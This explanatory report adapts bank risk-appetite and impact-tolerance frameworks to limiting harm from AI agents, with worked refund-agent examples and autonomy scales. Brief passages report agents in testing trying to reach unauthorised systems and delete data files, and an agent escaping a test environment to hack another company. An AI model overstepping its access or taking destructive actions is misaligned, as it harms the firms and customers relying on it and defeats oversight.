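# Setting explicit risk tolerances for AI agent autonomy inside organisations

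## Background: risk appetite in banks and AI agents at work

A risk tolerance is a limit that an organisation sets in advance on one kind of harm, such as the money it will lose to fraud in a year or the hours a service may be down. Since the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors (the public authorities that oversee financial firms) have expected bank boards to decide how much risk they accept, write it down and take responsibility for it. Organisations now face a similar decision about AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using software tools. An agent can pay a customer, edit a database or change a website, and a mistake in any of these actions can cause harm that the organisation could have limited in advance.

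Suppose an online retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to £200 each without approval, and the agent handles 3,000 requests a day. The manager who set the limit was thinking about a single bad refund. Nobody decided how much the firm could stand to lose in a day or a month, and the limit alone allows payments of up to £600,000 a day. If a flaw in the agent's instructions led it to pay a false claim on one request in twenty, at an average of £40, the firm would lose £6,000 a day. Every payment would be within the rules, and the firm would have no total loss figure at which to stop the agent. The same problem would arise if the retailer let the agent change software while customers were using it, except that the firm would measure the harm in hours of failed orders.

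Agents have attempted harmful actions in tests. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a case study of a large life insurer. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the insurer found its agents were open to manipulation and would try to enter systems they weren't authorised to use. One tried to delete data files. Because this happened in testing, it is evidence of what an agent may attempt, but it doesn't show how much harm such attempts cause.

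### What an agent can do, may do and can reach

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, defines an agent as a system that works in a loop. It plans how to make progress on a task, acts using the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. Its core is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text, surrounded by two layers of more ordinary software. The harness runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions and feeding the results back to the model. The scaffold connects the model to particular tools and services, which for the retailer would be the order database and the payment system.

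The refund system is an agent under this definition because it can look up an order, find that the delivery record contradicts the customer's claim, and ask for a photograph before paying. A chatbot that answers one question and stops does not qualify. Reid and colleagues caution that saying an agent "plans" describes a pattern in its output and does not imply human-like understanding or intent.

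People often confuse an agent's capability, autonomy and access. Capability is what the agent can do, such as read a blurred receipt correctly. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step. Access covers the data, tools, accounts and systems it can reach, and what it may do there. The retailer can change each of these separately. It could install a better model under the same rules, or keep the model and reduce its autonomy by making a clerk approve every refund above £50. It could also restrict access by letting the agent read the order database but not use the payment system. That agent might work all night unsupervised, but it could only produce a list of recommendations.

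The distinction matters for setting tolerances because different parties control each part. Capability depends largely on the company that trains the model, and may change when that company releases a new version. The firm that deploys the agent chooses its autonomy and access. Reid and colleagues treat autonomy as something the harness can regulate, through checkpoints where the agent must wait for approval. The consultation text of the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) instead defines agents partly by their independence. The first approach is more useful to a firm that wants to set limits, because it treats autonomy as something the firm can increase or reduce.

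Capability also differs from reliability. Reid and colleagues define capability as success under given conditions and reliability as consistent success over repeated trials, and they argue that reliability matters more in many settings. Language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and misstate their own confidence. Automated checks quickly expose many errors in software work, but refunds have no equivalent check, so a wrong refund is hard to spot until somebody audits it. An agent that makes 3,000 decisions a day and gets 99 per cent of them right still makes 30 mistakes a day.

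### How supervisors came to risk appetite

Before 2008 many banks were in something like the retailer's position, with plenty of controls on individual transactions but no agreed view of how much risk was too much. The Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of senior supervisors from seven countries, published *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* in 2009. The report identified, among the main weaknesses, the failure of some boards and top executives to decide how much risk their firm could accept, measure it and stay within that limit. It also criticised firms for giving risk-takers status and influence at the expense of the people meant to check them.

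The Group had asked twenty global institutions to compare their own practices with recommendations from the previous year, then interviewed fifteen of them again. The firms mostly reported full or partial compliance, but supervisors judged these self-assessments too positive overall.

The Senior Supervisors Group's 2009 letter attributed this failing to "some" boards. Fourteen months later, its *Observations on Developments in Risk Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010) attributed it to "most". Supervisors had also found little evidence that boards received definitive information on how the risk their firms were running compared with the risk they had agreed to run. "Some" and "most" were supervisors' judgements about a small set of very large firms, so there is better evidence that the problem existed than of how widespread it was.

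For the 2010 study, supervisors met directors, chief executives, risk and finance chiefs and business heads at fourteen global institutions. By then, most of the firms had a written risk appetite statement, but more than half reported that theirs had been in place for a year or less, and no firm had every element the supervisors considered good practice. Most boards were still too willing to accept whatever information management chose to show them.

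The study contains some evidence that a stated risk appetite can change what a firm does. One institution had a principle that its board and managers must understand every risk they took, and it left a profitable business because they did not understand the risk involved. The same line of business later caused large losses elsewhere. Another institution halved its stock of subprime assets, which derive from loans to borrowers with weak credit, before the crisis. Both examples are unnamed firms' own accounts of decisions that turned out well. Nobody collected the cases in which an appetite statement made a firm give up a business that would have been safe, so the examples show that the method can work but not how often it does.

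Progress was still mixed by early 2013. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on Risk Governance* (2013), in which national authorities examined one another's supervision and the practices of large firms, found good progress in defining boards' responsibilities, but nearly half the surveyed firms fell short of at least one criterion for the risk management function. Very few could give clear examples of using risk appetite in a strategic decision, according to The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013). In the 2010 interviews, by contrast, a majority of firms had described their appetite framework as clearly linked to strategic planning, though a firm can sincerely report such a link without being able to name a decision it changed.

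The reviewers recommended common definitions and guidance, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published both in November of that year. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) covers the framework as a whole, the written statement, the limits and the duties of each senior role in twelve pages. The document is mainly for supervisors of systemically important institutions, those whose failure would damage the wider financial system, although other firms may apply it in proportion to their size and complexity. FSB decisions are not legally binding, so the Principles depend on national supervisors, who should press firms to meet them and regularly discuss breaches with those firms.

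### Four terms and a small bank

The FSB's vocabulary is easiest to follow with numbers. The bank below is invented, and so are its figures.

The bank holds £100 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and its regulator requires at least £70 million. It can lose £30 million before it breaks a rule. This is its *risk capacity*, the most risk it could bear before breaching its obligations or failing. Under the Financial Stability Board's definition, capacity also depends on factors such as technical infrastructure, staff expertise and duties to customers, so a bank with ample capital but a poor computer system may have less capacity than its accounts show.

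The board wants to stay well below £30 million, so it decides that the bank should lose no more than £18 million in a severe but plausible bad year. That is its *risk appetite*, the total amount and the types of risk it is willing to take within capacity. The £12 million between the two figures is a buffer, which the Financial Stability Board had already called for in its February review.

A currency trader can't work out from an appetite of £18 million how much risk to take on a given day, so management divides the appetite into *risk limits*, measurable ceilings that each give part of it to a unit or an activity. The *risk profile* is the risk the bank is actually running at a given moment. Its risk staff estimate this by working out what each unit would lose if the bad year began today.

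| | Ceiling (£m) | Risk profile today (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk capacity, whole bank | 30 | 14.7 |
| Risk appetite, whole bank | 18 | 14.7 |
| Limit: lending | 10 | 8.0 |
| Limit: bond desk | 3 | 2.2 |
| Limit: currency desk | 2 | 2.4 |
| Limit: fraud, errors and system failures | 3 | 2.1 |

The currency desk is in breach because it is £0.4 million over its limit, even though it may not have lost any money and the bank as a whole is £3.3 million inside its appetite. Desk limits are useful because a breach can reveal trouble while the bank still has room to act. Adding up the units' losses may overstate the bank's risk, since it assumes that they all happen at once. But the total would be too low if trouble on one desk made another desk's losses larger than that desk had estimated on its own. The Financial Stability Board therefore tells firms to consider how risks interact across business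 lines when they set limits.

Under the Principles, the head of the currency desk should promptly report the breach to senior management and to the chief risk officer, the executive who monitors risk independently of the people taking it. If the breach is material and could push the whole bank past its appetite, the chief risk officer should report it to the board and the chief executive. The chief executive should have a policy for telling the board and the supervisor about serious breaches. The board should discuss the breach and make sure someone acts on it. Internal auditors should separately check that breaches are identified and reported to the right people.

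That would send fewer breaches to the board than the FSB's February review, nine months earlier, which described breaches in general as going to the board or its risk committee. The £0.4 million excess might well go no higher than the chief risk officer. The desk could reduce its positions, or management could move £0.4 million of unused room from the bond desk, with the board's approval where appropriate. The total would stay at £18 million.

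At the height of the crisis, one of the fourteen firms in the 2010 study breached its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. The business asked the board for a higher limit, and the board's risk committee refused. According to the Senior Supervisors Group, the committee's chair then spoke to the chief risk officer every week until the firm had brought its exposure back down. The limit held because the committee had the authority to refuse and used it, and because the firm could reduce this kind of exposure over a period of weeks.

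The Financial Stability Board deliberately left "tolerance" out of this vocabulary. It explained in a footnote that authors gave appetite, tolerance and limits slightly different meanings, and that for simplicity it would use only "appetite" and "limits". Three years earlier, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, had written of a bank's "risk tolerance/appetite" as though the two were the same.

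For agents, it is useful to bring back the word "tolerance" to mean the boundary on one specific risk. The invented bank can add its risks together because it measures them all in pounds. The retailer's agent might overpay customers, expose their addresses or take the website down, and there is no obvious way to add these harms together. Banks have the same problem with reputation and misconduct, and for these the FSB asks for written boundaries and indicators as well as numbers. In an organisation that runs agents, such harms may make up most of what the board has to decide about.

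In the terms of the Principles, the retailer's £200 cap is a limit without a risk appetite statement to support it. The retailer could write that statement in an afternoon, but the rest of the chain may still not work as it does in a bank, because so much of it relies on the person taking the risk. The head of a currency desk knows the limit, has a duty to report a breach, and can lose a bonus or a job for ignoring it. The Senior Supervisors Group thought such incentives were necessary because limits "do not by themselves offer enough accountability". An agent has no salary to lose, and it can issue thousands of refunds before a committee chair's weekly call.

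## Writing the board's statement of tolerable harm

A board statement such as "We have a low appetite for AI risk" doesn't give managers a limit they can apply, because it contains no amount or period. For example, the refund manager at another invented online retailer, a US company larger than the one above, must choose whether an AI agent may pay up to $50 or up to $500 without approval. Either figure fits a low appetite. If agents' mistakes have cost the retailer $300,000 by June, the finance chief can call that high and the head of customer service can call it low, and neither can prove the other wrong. Nobody can divide "low" among several agents or tell when an agent has breached it.

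A vague statement that the board's tolerance for harm is "low" might still do some good with human staff. A clerk who hears that the directors are cautious may check a doubtful claim more carefully. If somebody copied the same statement into an agent's instructions, what "low" meant in practice would depend on how another company had trained the model, and the directors wouldn't know what that meaning was.

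### What makes a statement usable

The Financial Stability Board's Principles of 2013 list what a bank's risk appetite statement should contain, and a retailer can borrow most of the list. The directors start with how much loss the firm can bear, then set a maximum well below that for each material risk and for all of them together. Suppose the retailer can lose $20 million in a year before it breaks the terms of its bank loan. The maximum for losses caused by agents has to be far lower, since a warehouse fire or a poor Christmas would draw on the same $20 million.

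The statement has to cover bad conditions as well as normal ones. The FSB's example for a bank is losing access to all unsecured funding (money borrowed without collateral) for up to twelve months. A retailer might consider its model supplier releasing a faulty version in the busiest week of the year, or fraudsters finding and sharing a wording that gets claims approved. An average over quiet months would miss both. The FSB also wants the statement to include the assumptions behind the firm's plans. If the directors assumed 2,400 refund requests a day and the number doubles, they know to review their figures.

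The board should explain, in the written boundaries that accompany the numbers, why it accepts some risks and avoids others. These reasons help managers deal with cases nobody foresaw. If a manager knows that the board forbade agents to delete customer records because nobody could restore them, the manager can work out that the same objection applies to overwriting those records.

Management must be able to split the numbers into limits and add them up again. This is possible with dollars lost in a year but not with traffic-light ratings, because three departments' amber ratings can't be added together. The FSB also tells banks to consider their customers' interests when they decide how much risk to accept. A retailer that counted only its own losses might record nothing when an agent gave a customer's address to a stranger.

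It also matters who approves the statement. At some institutions senior managers approve it and the board only notes it. The Financial Stability Board observed that boards which approve the statement tend to understand the firm's risk appetite better. It gave no figures, and the reason may be that directors who already care about risk are more likely to insist on a vote. Even so, a vote takes little time and gives directors an occasion to ask why the ceiling is $600,000 rather than $300,000.

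The FSB told supervisors to read board minutes and talk to directors, rather than rely on the vote itself, to check that the board had not simply rubber-stamped management's proposal. An ordinary retailer has no supervisor to do this, but its directors could at least make sure the minutes record which figures they questioned and which they changed.

### The FSB's 2026 report on AI

In 2026 the FSB addressed AI directly in its *Sound Practices* report, issuing a consultation text on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the work, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). The FSB accelerated its timetable to keep pace with advances in AI, and it planned the final report as part of the United States' programme for the G20 group of large economies. Michelle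 Bowman chaired the committee on supervisory and regulatory cooperation, which was responsible for the report. The Global Financial Markets Association addressed the industry's comments to her in July (GFMA, 2026).

DIGIT lists the report's twelve practices in their final form. Four concern the whole organisation: strategy and oversight, accountability, risk management, and the ability to adapt. The other eight concern particular AI systems, including the first risk assessment, choice of model, data, testing, human oversight, security and outside suppliers. All twelve are voluntary, and a small firm or a low-risk use may need only some of them. The law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out in June that the FSB had not designed the practices for the risks of frontier (most advanced) models, although some would help with those risks too.

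In the first practice in its consultation text, the Financial Stability Board asks boards and senior managers to consider AI risks whenever they set or review the firm's risk appetite and tolerance, and to set clear boundaries for using AI. They should consider how much autonomy a system has, how it could affect customers, what the law requires, and how far the firm depends on outside data and technology. They may also prohibit specific uses, such as fully automated decision-making in critical business areas.

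This is a sensible list of considerations, but a board could work through all of it and still write "low appetite for AI risk". The practice includes no suggested wording and no unit of harm. Its case study is about training and adoption. Some large financial groups had set numerical targets for the benefits of AI, such as productivity and cost, and admitted that good measures were hard to find. Others restricted staff to specified tools. The case study gives no figure for the harm any of them would accept.

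A footnote in the consultation text brings back the word "tolerance", which the FSB had left out in 2013, and defines it as the boundaries of specific risks that a firm "can take or withstand". The word "withstand" could mislead a board into writing down only what the firm could withstand, which is its capacity rather than its tolerance.

The final version makes stronger recommendations on human oversight of agents, including clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to the Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report. The FSB also dropped a guideline that firms should treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". That warning gives the directors a reason to write the statement in terms of losses people can count and actions people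 can block, rather than rely on an agent to understand what they meant.

### Capping the average, capping the disaster, or forbidding the act

The simplest ceiling is on *expected loss*, the average loss over all the ways a year could go. To estimate it, the retailer multiplies each possible loss by its chance of happening and adds up the results. If its agents make about 12,000 wrong refunds in a year at an average of $40 each, those contribute $480,000. A 2 per cent chance of a $2 million website failure adds $40,000, for a total of $520,000.

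This form suits errors that are frequent, small and easy to price. It is also easy to divide among agents, because their expected losses add up even when they tend to fail together. Its defect is that it limits only the average loss, so it can permit a disastrous one. With a ceiling of $600,000, the retailer could run a 12 per cent chance each year of losing $5 million, provided it lost nothing otherwise, because 12 per cent of $5 million is $600,000.

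A board that dislikes those odds can cap the chance of a severe event directly, for instance by allowing at most a 1 per cent chance each year of losing $5 million or more. On its own, this ceiling would let agents lose $4.9 million every year. The table applies both ceilings to four invented patterns of loss, each taken alone.

| Pattern of loss | Expected loss a year | Chance of losing $5m or more | Under $600,000 expected? | Under 1% chance? |
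|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund errors costing $550,000 every year | $550,000 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing errors costing $2m every year | $2m | 0% | No | Yes |
| 4% chance of a $10m website failure | $400,000 | 4% | Yes | No |
| 0.5% chance of a $100m data leak | $500,000 | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |

The data leak passes both tests, although it would cost five times what the retailer can afford. The amount by which a loss exceeds $5 million affects these tests only through the average loss, which stays low if the loss is unlikely enough. A board that uses these two ceilings still has to consider separately the losses that would put the firm out of business.

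The board also can't check its 1 per cent ceiling against experience. If the true chance of a $5 million loss were 5 per cent a year, five times the ceiling, the retailer would still have a 77 per cent chance of going five years without one. Agents make this worse, because a new model or tool can change the odds long before five years have passed. The Financial Stability Board notes in the consultation text that some agents' errors may appear only in live use, and that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them. The 1 per cent is therefore a judgement based on tests and imagined scenarios. It is still useful, because setting it makes people write down the scenarios and argue about them.

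A flat prohibition needs no such estimate. The directors name an action that agents must not take, and the firm sets up its systems to block it. This suits irreversible harm, and the Financial Stability Board warns that an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible to remedy. In the life insurer's test, one agent tried to delete data files, which is a reason to take the risk of deletion seriously.

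Prohibiting an act also gives up everything useful it would have achieved. Some prohibitions are easier to check than others. Staff can confirm before launch that no agent makes final decisions in a critical business area, but they can't check a rule that "no agent may harm a customer" in the same way, and would learn of a breach only when the customer complained. A board would do best to keep prohibitions few, and to word each one so that an engineer can enforce it by withholding a specific permission from the agent.

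### Assuming that the failure has already happened

British regulators offer another way to avoid guessing at probabilities. They introduced the *impact tolerance* in a 2018 discussion paper, according to The Investment Association's *Impact Tolerances* (2021). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks and insurers, defines it as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service. Firms must measure it in time, and may add other measures such as the number of interrupted transactions. When setting it, they assume that a disruption will occur and ignore its cause and probability.

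The PRA suggests that a firm start by assuming a service is unavailable for some period and judging what would follow. If the firm would be safe, it considers longer periods until it reaches the point where more disruption would endanger the firm itself, an insurer's policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. If that point comes after five days, the tolerance must be no longer than five days, and it must hold at peak times too.

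An impact tolerance stays the same however unlikely the event, whereas a risk appetite may allow a fairly large loss if it is unlikely enough. The PRA expects that a disruption severe enough to test the impact tolerance would probably also take the firm past its risk appetite.

To apply this to its refund agent, the retailer can suppose that the agent has gone wrong and is paying the maximum on every request. The finance chief considers progressively larger losses and concludes that at $1.2 million in one incident the firm would miss a payment to suppliers, who would stop delivering. The agent receives about 100 requests an hour, or 300 after Christmas. With a cap of $500 per refund, it could pay out $50,000 an hour in ordinary weeks and $150,000 at the peak, so staff would have less than 24 hours to notice and stop it, or less than 8 at the peak. With a cap of $50, they would have ten days,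 or a little over three at the peak.

If staff check refund totals only on working days, three days may pass between checks over a long weekend, which rules out $500 and just permits $50. The refund manager could still choose $500 if somebody checked the totals every few hours. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent fails, but it does assume that the number of requests stays near its usual peak. Fraudsters who had found a flaw would send far more, so the retailer would also need a ceiling on refunds per hour.

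The British approach is especially useful for deciding when to switch the agent off, which is itself a disruption. The PRA recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure that the underlying data are correct. If the retailer knows that customers will put up with three days without refunds, its staff can stop the agent at the first sign of trouble and investigate. Without that figure, whoever is on duty has to decide whether a possible fault justifies angering customers, and may well leave the agent running.

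Impact tolerances therefore suit new agents with no record of failures, and harm that grows the longer a fault continues. They work poorly when the harm is immediate, as when an agent publishes customers' addresses. They also leave out frequency, since the PRA tells firms to consider only a single disruption. An agent that lost $1 million in a separate incident every month would stay within the retailer's tolerance each time but cost it $12 million a year, so the retailer still needs its ceiling on expected loss.

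British firms must be able to stay within their tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios, so somebody still has to consider probability when deciding what is plausible. That judgement is rougher than choosing between 1 and 2 per cent, and directors are probably better able to make it. AI companies have mostly avoided probabilities in another way, by tying their safeguards to what a model can do.

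### A statement for the retailer

The retailer's directors might approve the following text.

> We use AI agents to handle refunds, update our website and maintain customer records because they do this work faster and at lower cost. We accept that they will make mistakes, within three limits. Expected losses from agent errors may be at most $600,000 a year. The chance that agents cause losses of $5 million or more in a year may be at most 1%. No agent may irrecoverably delete customer data. These limits apply to all our agents together, including those we buy from suppliers, in peak season as well as in normal weeks. Losses include wrong payments, repairs, lost sales, fines and compensation to customers. We assume 2,400 refund requests a day and will review these figures if that changes.

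The directors would keep impact tolerances in a separate list, since each belongs to a particular service.

The figures in the first two clauses are choices, and the directors should be able to explain them. In this invented case, clerks' mistakes used to cost about $400,000 a year. The agents save $3 million a year in wages, and in return the directors will accept mistakes that cost 50 per cent more than the clerks' did. A loss of $5 million would wipe out roughly a year's profit and use up a quarter of the firm's capacity. A 1 per cent chance each year comes to nearly 10 per cent over ten years, and directors who find that uncomfortable should choose a lower figure before they vote.

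The word "expectation" means that the first boundary's ceiling applies to an average, and some years will be worse than average. If agents cost the retailer $700,000 one year, that doesn't prove that anyone broke the boundary, but it does give the risk staff a reason to recheck their estimate. Actual losses are easier to audit, but a retailer that wanted a boundary on them would have to set it higher than $600,000 or expect to exceed it quite often through bad luck alone.

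The word "irrecoverably" is there to keep the agents useful, since an agent can still remove a duplicate record if a copy survives somewhere it can't reach. Privacy laws in many places let customers demand that a firm permanently erase their data, so the retailer needs a clerk, or a simple program that isn't an agent, to carry out the final deletion.

The refund manager can now test the two caps against the first clause. At 2,400 requests a day, the agent handles 876,000 a year. Suppose it wrongly pays 1 per cent of them, or 8,760. If a wrong payment averages $30 under the $50 cap, the expected loss is about $263,000, which leaves room under the directors' $600,000 ceiling for losses from the retailer's other agents. If it averages $90 under the $500 cap, the expected loss is about $788,000, and the refund agent alone would put the firm over the ceiling. The number of requests comes from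 the order records, but the 1 per cent is so far only a guess, and the manager can't responsibly choose a cap without finding out how often the agent is wrong.

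## Measuring an agent's autonomy, access and failure rate

The refund manager's 1 per cent is a guess about one agent, while the board's ceilings apply to all the retailer's agents together. Before anyone can measure errors, the retailer has to find out which agents it runs and what each can access. If the website team gave an agent permission to change prices and told nobody, the finance chief will leave that agent out of every total.

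### Listing the agents

The Financial Stability Board recommends in its consultation text that firms keep a record of each AI use from the start. The record covers the system's purpose, its approved and prohibited uses, who is accountable for it, its data sources, the other systems and suppliers it depends on, and its test results. Some large international banks keep these records in a central inventory with dedicated software, while some banks that use less AI keep them in a spreadsheet. For agents, banks have added an identifier, the tools the agent can use, its components and its guardrails.

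Some banks use the same agent in several products, so in addition to product-level records, they track the agent's permitted uses and known risks in one place. The more advanced banks "certify" an agent, meaning staff review it and approve it for use within defined boundaries, and they record the certification and permitted scope in the inventory. Under such a system, a refund agent certified to pay customers would need another review before it paid suppliers, even with the same model and payment tool, because invoices are larger and attract different frauds. The Financial Stability Board gives no figures on whether certified agents cause less harm, and it expects these records to change as practice develops.

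If the retailer's manager starts with the lower cap of $50 and sends larger claims to a clerk, the refund agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Refund manager |
| Permitted scope | Decide customers' refund claims; pay up to $50 without approval |
| Prohibited | Paying suppliers or staff; changing a customer's payment details |
| Model | Supplier, model name and exact version |
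| Instructions | Version number and date of last change |
| Tools and permissions | Order database (read), courier tracking (read), case notes (write), payment system (write) |
| Depends on | Fraud-scoring program run by the finance team |
| Tests | Date, number of trials, errors found, model version tested |

An entry like this can go out of date within a day. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) points out that a bank's traditional model inventory is designed for models that stay the same until the bank changes them. But an agent chooses its tools as it works, a colleague can edit its instructions, and the supplier can replace the underlying model without the bank doing anything. The paper proposes software that builds the inventory from the agents' configuration files, rescans whenever someone changes a file, and blocks any agent that the inventory doesn't list as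 validated. This software can't detect an agent with no file to scan, such as one that an employee runs from a personal account, so firms have to look for those agents separately.

The list of permissions also shows only what an agent is supposed to reach. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. An inventory entry for that agent would presumably have listed only the test environment. The Financial Stability Board suggests that firms monitor which tools and data their agents actually use, and look for signs such as an agent querying databases that its task doesn't require. For the retailer, that means comparing the "tools and permissions" line with the access logs.

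### Three scales for autonomy

An inventory can also include a grade for each agent's autonomy, and researchers have proposed several ways to assign one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by its user's role. Like Reid and colleagues, they treat autonomy as a design choice. In their example, a user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only the user's role changes from level to level, while the model, tools and request stay the same.

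At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who plans the research and asks the agent for search terms or summaries. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*, who edits the agent's draft plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and works for long stretches, and the user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, involved only when the stakes are high. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who does little except shut the agent down in an emergency.

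This scale is quick to apply, because an assessor can tell people's roles from how they work with the agent. But it ignores access, so an agent that runs unsupervised with only a calculator, an example from Feng and colleagues, would get a high grade.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, developed their scale at the oil company ExxonMobil, whose existing AI review process worked well for older systems but needed updating for agents. They thought Feng and colleagues had described human roles clearly but had not provided a procedure for deciding which level an agent should have. Their own scale has five levels of allowed autonomy:

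- **A1 ("hands on"):** a person calls the agent for one bounded task and corrects any mistake directly.
- **A2 ("instructions on"):** the agent gives advice, and people carry out every action.
- **A3 ("eyes on"):** the agent acts under supervision. Someone must approve each action, or be able to reverse it, or have a safeguard in place against its effects.
- **A4 ("mind on"):** people set goals and constraints in advance and don't approve individual steps, even irreversible ones.
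- **A5 ("mind off"):** people set policy, and the agent makes and carries out decisions within it.

Reviewers first grade the agent's capability from C1 to C5, and that grade sets the highest permission level they may consider. An agent at C3, which can complete tasks that people define, can have at most A3. They then assess whether the risk is acceptable at that level. If it isn't, they consider lower levels, and if the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues expect most real agents to operate between A1 and A3.

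The procedure depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which reviewers answer with the company's existing risk questionnaire. A firm without a stated tolerance could follow every step and still have no agreed basis for answering it.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj designed a numerical score for financial firms instead. It combines *I*, the greatest harm a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10; *A*, the agent's autonomy, from 1 to 5; and *T*, a total for its tools, which can't exceed 20:

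R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

An autonomy score of 1 means a person approves every action, and 5 means nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds to *T* according to the damage it could do. A tool that reads internal data adds 0.5, one that reads an outside service adds 1, one that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes adds 5. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above go into Tier 1, which has the most demanding tests. Those that score from 15.2 up to 28.5 go into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3.

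The ceiling on *T* stops a long list of harmless tools from dominating the score. One of the 17 invented agents in the simulation searches documents with 60 read-only tools. Simply adding its tool points to I × A would give it a score of 32 and place it among the riskiest agents. With the ceiling, it scores 9.2 and falls into Tier 3.

Under the formula, human approval also lowers an agent's score a great deal. An agent that makes wire transfers, with the maximum impact of 10 and the maximum tool total of 20, scores 6 + 8 = 14 if a person approves every transfer. That puts it in Tier 3, where the only required test is a check on its outputs. This is reasonable if the person examines each transfer, but much less so if they approve whatever appears on the screen.

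### One agent on all three scales

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the refund agent is at level 4 if the clerk who decides claims above $50 counts as the user. But they define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here is the customer, who approves nothing. They also allow the user to be another AI system, so an agent could be at level 4 without any person approving its work. A firm that adopts this scale should specify which employee's role it is grading.

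Zheng and colleagues would probably rate the refund agent's capability as C3, since it completes a task that people have defined, so A3 is the highest level they would allow it. The agent issues a $40 refund without anyone's approval, and the retailer may struggle to get the money back, so it qualifies for A3 only if reviewers accept the $50 cap as a safeguard. Reviewers who don't would say that the agent is operating at A4, above its permitted level, and would ask for a change, such as holding each payment for a day so that staff could cancel it.

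The manager might give the agent an impact of 4, thinking of a single bad refund. Its autonomy is also 4, the score for agents that carry out routine actions without review and refer exceptions to a person. Its four tools add up to 0.5 + 1 + 2.5 + 5 = 9. The agent's score is therefore 0.6 × (4 × 4) + 0.4 × 9 = 13.2, which puts it in Tier 3. An impact of 5 would raise the score to 15.6 and put the agent in Tier 2. The finance chief, thinking of the $1.2 million incident that would stop supplies, might choose an impact of 8, which gives 22.8. Because the result depends on who chooses the impact, the paper recommends that the business owner assign the impact score and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersign it.

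| Scale | What determines the grade | Refund agent's grade | Effect of raising the cap from $50 to $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Level 4 of 5 | None |
| Zheng and colleagues | Capability, approval, reversibility, acceptable risk | A3 or A4 of 5 | None, unless reviewers no longer accept the cap as a safeguard |
| Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj | Impact, autonomy, tools | 13.2 of 38, Tier 3 | None, unless someone raises the impact score |

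An agent can be highly autonomous and still fairly unimportant, so it can have a high level on one scale and a low tier on another without contradiction. But a rule such as "agents above level 3 need the risk committee's approval" is ambiguous unless it names the scale. The refund agent would need approval under the scale in the first row of the table, but might not under the one in the second.

The last column is a bigger problem for anyone setting limits, because the largest unapproved payment could increase tenfold without changing any of the three grades. The grades help the retailer decide how carefully to review an agent, but it can't add them up or compare them with its $600,000 ceiling.

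### Measuring in hours, dollars and copies

The retailer can get more usable figures from its own records. *Unattended running time* is the longest period an agent acts without anyone checking the results. People sometimes measure the length of a single job instead. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of deploying agents in 2026 that could run autonomously for hours, and said that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. The refund agent finishes each claim within minutes, but with checks only on working days, it runs unattended for 72 hours over a long weekend.

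The *share of actions that a person approves* depends on whether the retailer counts claims or dollars. Suppose that 2,160 of the day's 2,400 claims are for $50 or less and average $30, and the other 240, which the clerk decides, average $180. The clerk decides 10 per cent of the claims but 40 per cent of the money. The percentage by value is more relevant to a ceiling in dollars. The percentage by number would be better for an agent that handles customers' addresses, because a small order can expose as much as a large one. Neither percentage measures how carefully the clerk checked the claims.

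*Reversibility* needs testing, because staff may assume they can undo an action without ever having tried. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that saves changes to a source code repository, where engineers can restore an earlier version, with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process, where they can't. Refunds fall somewhere in between. The retailer could try to recover 50 mistaken payments and record how much came back and how long it took. If it recovered a third of the money within a month, recording that in the inventory would be more informative than writing "reversible".

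The *largest loss per action* is the most that one action could cost, given the agent's permissions. For the refund agent this is $50 if the payment system rejects anything larger. If the cap appears only in the agent's instructions, the largest loss is the largest refund the payment system will accept. Other agents are harder to assess. One command from the website agent might change the price of a single lamp or of the whole catalogue, so someone has to check how many prices a command can change.

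The *number of parallel copies* has no close equivalent among human staff. A retailer can run 20 copies of an agent as easily as one, and all 20 use the same model and instructions. A false claim that causes one copy to make a mistake is therefore likely to cause the same mistake in the others. Because one fault can make many copies fail together (a common-cause failure), the firm can't assume that good work by the other copies will offset one copy's mistakes.

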